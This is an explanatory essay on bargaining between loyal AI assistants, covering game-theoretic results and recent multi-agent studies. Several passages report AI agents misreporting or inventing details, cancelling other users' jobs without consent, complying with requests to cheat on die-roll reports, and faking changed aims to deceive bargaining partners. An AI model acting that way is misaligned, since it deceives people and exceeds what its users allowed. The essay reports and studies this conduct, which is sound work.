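Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,200 euros. Both sides name a price, and if Carl's is at least as high as Anna's, he buys the piano at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, Anna asks for two thirds of her value plus 300 euros, and Carl offers two thirds of his plus 100. If the piano is worth 600 to her and 840 to him, she asks for 700 and he offers 660. They don't trade, although a sale at 720 would have made each of them 120 euros better off.

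In this equilibrium, Carl buys the piano only if he values it at least 300 euros more than Anna does. They miss 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, but those sales would have gained them the least, so they still achieve 84 percent of the possible benefit. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure would achieve more on average in this case.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, so cleverer assistants can't escape it by exchanging more messages. They would have to change one of its conditions, for example by letting each side verify what the piano is worth to the other. An outsider could also pay them to be honest, but this would cost at least 200 euros per negotiation on average, which is the average gain from perfectly efficient trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* studies a different setting, in which people's wealth affects how much they value the object. There, a carefully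 chosen lottery over who gets it can make trade efficient.

An impartial aggregator has an advantage if it can require people to take part, because it could then use the expected-externality rule. That rule is efficient but can leave some people worse off than if they had stayed out, so loyal assistants would advise those people not to take part.

### Assistants with tougher aims than their owners

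In a game of chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Anna could similarly lock her assistant's settings so that it claims B is worth only 0.4 as much as A, then show Carl the settings. He then gets 0.333 if he is honest and 0.3 if he exaggerates, so he reports honestly. Economists call it *strategic delegation* when a person appoints an agent whose aims are tougher than their own.

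Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider AI systems that rewrite their own aims to gain an advantage in bargaining. For example, two agents must agree on how to split 100 dollars or get nothing. If one rewrites its aims so that it would find any share below 80 dollars terrible, the other will probably let it have 80. If both do this, they get nothing.

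The tactic works only if the other side can see the agent's aims and believes they are real. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could let a trusted program inspect their code and reveal only their aims. But an agent would rather fake the change and keep its old aims, or arrange to switch back later, so others have good reason to be suspicious. Anna could likewise show Carl one set of instructions and give her assistant another.

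Committing to a strategy in advance can also make people fairer. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they had to program an agent to play for them. One explanation is that they can't react angrily to an offer during the game because they have already set the agent's strategy.

Some owners can gain even if nobody else sees their instructions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study software agents that play the same game many times and learn from the results. Each agent loyally tries to do as well as possible for its owner against the others' behaviour, but it doesn't consider how its own behaviour will change theirs. An owner who understands this can compensate by misreporting their preferences to the agent.

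In one of their examples, scaled here to whole numbers, two firms sell the same product. The price is 60 euros minus one euro for each unit the two firms make, and each unit costs 30 euros to make. Each firm tells its agent this cost, and the agent decides how much to produce.

| What the firms tell their agents | Units made by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the true cost of 30 | 10, 10 | 40 | 100, 100 |
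| The first reports 22.50, the second 30 | 15, 7.5 | 37.50 | 112.50, 56.25 |
| Both report 24 | 12, 12 | 36 | 72, 72 |

The first firm's lie makes its agent produce too much, so the other agent cuts back. If both firms lie, each reports 24 in equilibrium and earns less than if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Customers benefit, though, because the price falls from 40 to 36 euros.

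Misleading one's own agent doesn't always do harm. In some games Kolumbus and Nisan examine, it leaves both owners better off. In others, where one player's gain tends to be the other's loss, both owners lie in equilibrium and do exactly as well as if they had been honest.

They also report, from a companion paper on auctions, that owners of learning agents can gain by misreporting their values to their agents when the winner pays the second-highest bid, but do best to report them truthfully when winners pay their own bids. The opposite is true for people who bid in person, so a rule that makes people honest may stop doing so once learning agents bid for them.

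A more capable assistant would anticipate the other side's reactions, so its owner would have less need to lie to it. The first firm could report its true cost of 30, and its agent would work out that producing 15 units was worthwhile. But if the other side can see an assistant's aims, the owner may still want to make those aims tougher.

### Who can afford to walk away

Even when everyone is honest, a bargain depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. Suppose Anna's piano is already in the living room. If the talks fail, things stay as they are, which is worth 0.3 to Anna and nothing to Carl. The Nash solution is then A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, which gives Anna 0.45 and Carl 0.3. If Anna would instead get her complete music room when the talks fail, she has nothing to gain from any agreement, and Carl gets nothing. An impartial aggregator using the sum rule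 would choose the sitting room in both cases.

Anna also has a reason to overstate how well she could manage without an agreement. Her assistant might say that she is thinking of moving out, or that she doesn't mind if the argument lasts for months. Carl's assistant can hardly check either claim.

Other companies can also affect an owner's bargaining position. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a user, the provider of the user's AI agent, and a platform on which the user has an account. Whoever controls whether the agent may operate the account is in a stronger position when they negotiate. For example, if a shopping site blocks outside assistants, even a loyal assistant can't do much for its owner there.

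In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of AI agents to find out how they go wrong. In one of the problems they describe, an agent that knows the other side's limits uses them to choose its opening offer and get as much as possible. In another, an agent leaves out or invents details in a report to increase its own payoff. Warnings and fairness instructions often failed to stop agents from exploiting one another when nothing in the environment enforced them.

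If Carl's assistant learned that Anna would accept the sitting room, it could push for a lottery between B and C. A loyal assistant's privacy is therefore useful in bargaining as well as valuable for its own sake. But keeping quiet doesn't always protect a secret. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that must defend a castle and can't lie. If the castle is strong, the AI will say so, so an attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Similarly, if Anna's assistant never lies and always mentions strong objections, Carl can infer from its silence that she doesn't have one.

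Results also depend on how skilled each assistant is. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests how well language models bargain for the firms they represent by comparing them with the theoretical equilibrium. This comparison shows whether an agent wins money from the other side, wastes it through delay, or accepts a deal worse than none. The paper also cites earlier evidence that results vary considerably between principals even when all of them delegate.

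People may not let the assistant act for them. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants tended to prefer an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, perhaps because they wanted to stay in control or didn't know how good it was. Refusing to delegate also hurt the other participants, who received worse offers. Some of this apparent loss may have been deliberate, because people sometimes gave up part of the total gain to make the result more equal.

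### Assistants that also consider outsiders

Many designs fall between full loyalty and full impartiality. Russell's machine, for instance, might give its owner's preferences extra weight without ignoring everyone else's. Such a design limits the harm an assistant does to others on its owner's behalf, but it brings back a reason to exaggerate preferences.

Suppose Anna wants to play the piano late at night. Playing is worth 10 to her and would harm a neighbour by 6, on a shared scale. Her assistant counts harm to outsiders at half weight, so an honest complaint counts as 3 and she may play. If the neighbour claims a harm of 25, it counts as 12.5 and the assistant stops her. Anna can answer by claiming that playing is worth 15 to her or that the neighbour is a heavy sleeper. She now has a reason to mislead her own assistant, which she didn't have when it counted only her interests.

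Giving outsiders less weight makes their exaggeration less effective, but it also protects them less. Suppose nobody can claim a harm greater than 100. If Anna's assistant gives outsiders half weight, a false complaint can stop anything worth less than 50 to her, but at one tenth it can stop only things worth less than 10. A real harm of 80 would then count as only 8, so Anna could go ahead for a pleasure worth 9.

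The same problem arises when the assistants negotiate over the living room. If Anna's assistant gives Carl's utility a weight of 0.6, the sitting room scores 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64 and the music room 0.6, so the assistant won't push for the music room. But Anna can get it to do so by claiming that the sitting room is worth only 0.3 to her, which lowers that room's score to 0.54. She had no reason to do this when she cared about Carl herself. An assistant that gives other people's utility more weight than its owner does gives the owner a reason to deceive it.

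Nobody can change a fixed rule, such as no piano after ten, by exaggerating. But the rule also bans late playing when the neighbour is on holiday, and allows playing at nine when the neighbour is ill and needs quiet. Fixed rules are probably best for serious, fairly predictable harms, and bargaining for the rest.

### One coordinator or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two main designs. In one, a single AI agent, the coordinator, acted for every user. In the other, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The researchers tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in which people shared something scarce.

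The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as percentages of the best achievable outcome. In the clinic, success meant booking an urgent patient in time and finding a new appointment for the patient who lost their slot.

| What the users shared | One coordinator | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

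The fourth setting involved group meals and trips, and one person in each group had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Much of the damage seems to have come from poor coordination. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the group bookings, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent responsible for ordering, but that agent had often placed the order before the message arrived. More communication didn't always help, as Opus 5 agents in the clinic did better with only the shared notes and calendar than when they could also message one another.

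In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an agent that overrode other users could still raise the group's total.

Agents also made claims about people that had no support in the information they had, in 58 percent of the group-booking runs with Opus 5 and 53 percent of those with Sonnet 5. An unsupported claim may be a simple mistake rather than exaggeration on an owner's behalf. Paliskara and colleagues used an AI judge to identify these claims and didn't compare its verdicts with human ones. They also don't show that the claims caused the worse results.

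Different changes helped in different settings:

- **Computing budget.** The researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Groups of four and eight users then did better than the coordinator, but groups of sixteen didn't.
- **Code queue.** A lead and a shared order of priority, with the last item dropped, raised the score to 97 percent.
- **Clinic.** Firmer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from relatives raised success to 95.3 percent.
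- **Group bookings.** The researchers blocked each order until the agent had read its messages, then reran cases that had failed. Opus 5 met the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent when nothing changed.

The first two changes restore part of the coordinator's role. A lead that ranks everyone's jobs has to judge how important each one is, so users would have the same reason to exaggerate to it.

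The experiment used scripted requests, so it doesn't measure that problem. In the computing task, for example, each user's opening message gave the deadlines and consequences that showed how important each job was. Real users who knew how the coordinator chose would be tempted to make every deadline sound critical. The coordinator's lead therefore shows the benefit of having one agent in charge when requests are honest. Exaggeration might shrink that lead, but it could also make negotiations between separate agents worse.

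Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. This might prevent some of the interference they saw, but it would also make the agents vulnerable to exaggerated claims from outsiders.

### Letting an assistant do the lying

Loyal assistants may also make people more willing to lie to others. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report private die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it.

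| How people reported the rolls | Honest people |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could ask for profit without saying how to get it. The researchers suggest that this lets people avoid feeling dishonest. Anna might hesitate to tell Carl that she hates the sitting room but feel comfortable telling her assistant to get her the music room, and she may never know if the assistant lies to get it.

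About a quarter of the instructions people wrote in ordinary language were, by the writers' own account, requests for some cheating. People didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. But about half of the humans who received an instruction to cheat fully refused, even though they would earn more by obeying, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task worked best but usually didn't stop all the cheating.

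The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny. On the other hand, a die roll has a definite result, so a model can tell when it is misreporting one. An assistant that overstates how much Anna dislikes the sitting room might not recognise this as a lie, especially if she has already exaggerated to it.

Institutions that receive claims from many people face this problem on a larger scale. A tax office or housing authority is supposed to treat everyone equally, but it will increasingly read claims written by loyal assistants, much as transplant systems rely on doctors who are loyal to their patients. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues tested delegated tax evasion, where cheating harms other people. There is still little evidence from real institutions, though *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) cites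 work by Holz and colleagues on AI assistance with property-tax appeals.

AI help could make such appeals fairer, because people with a good case but poor writing skills would no longer lose to people who write well. It could also make the appeals less informative. When a careful appeal takes an evening to write, many people with weak cases won't bother, so the effort is some evidence of a strong case. Once an assistant can write one in a minute, almost everyone can send one, and the office learns little from how strongly it is worded. The office would do better to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on the writing, such as the sale prices of similar houses.
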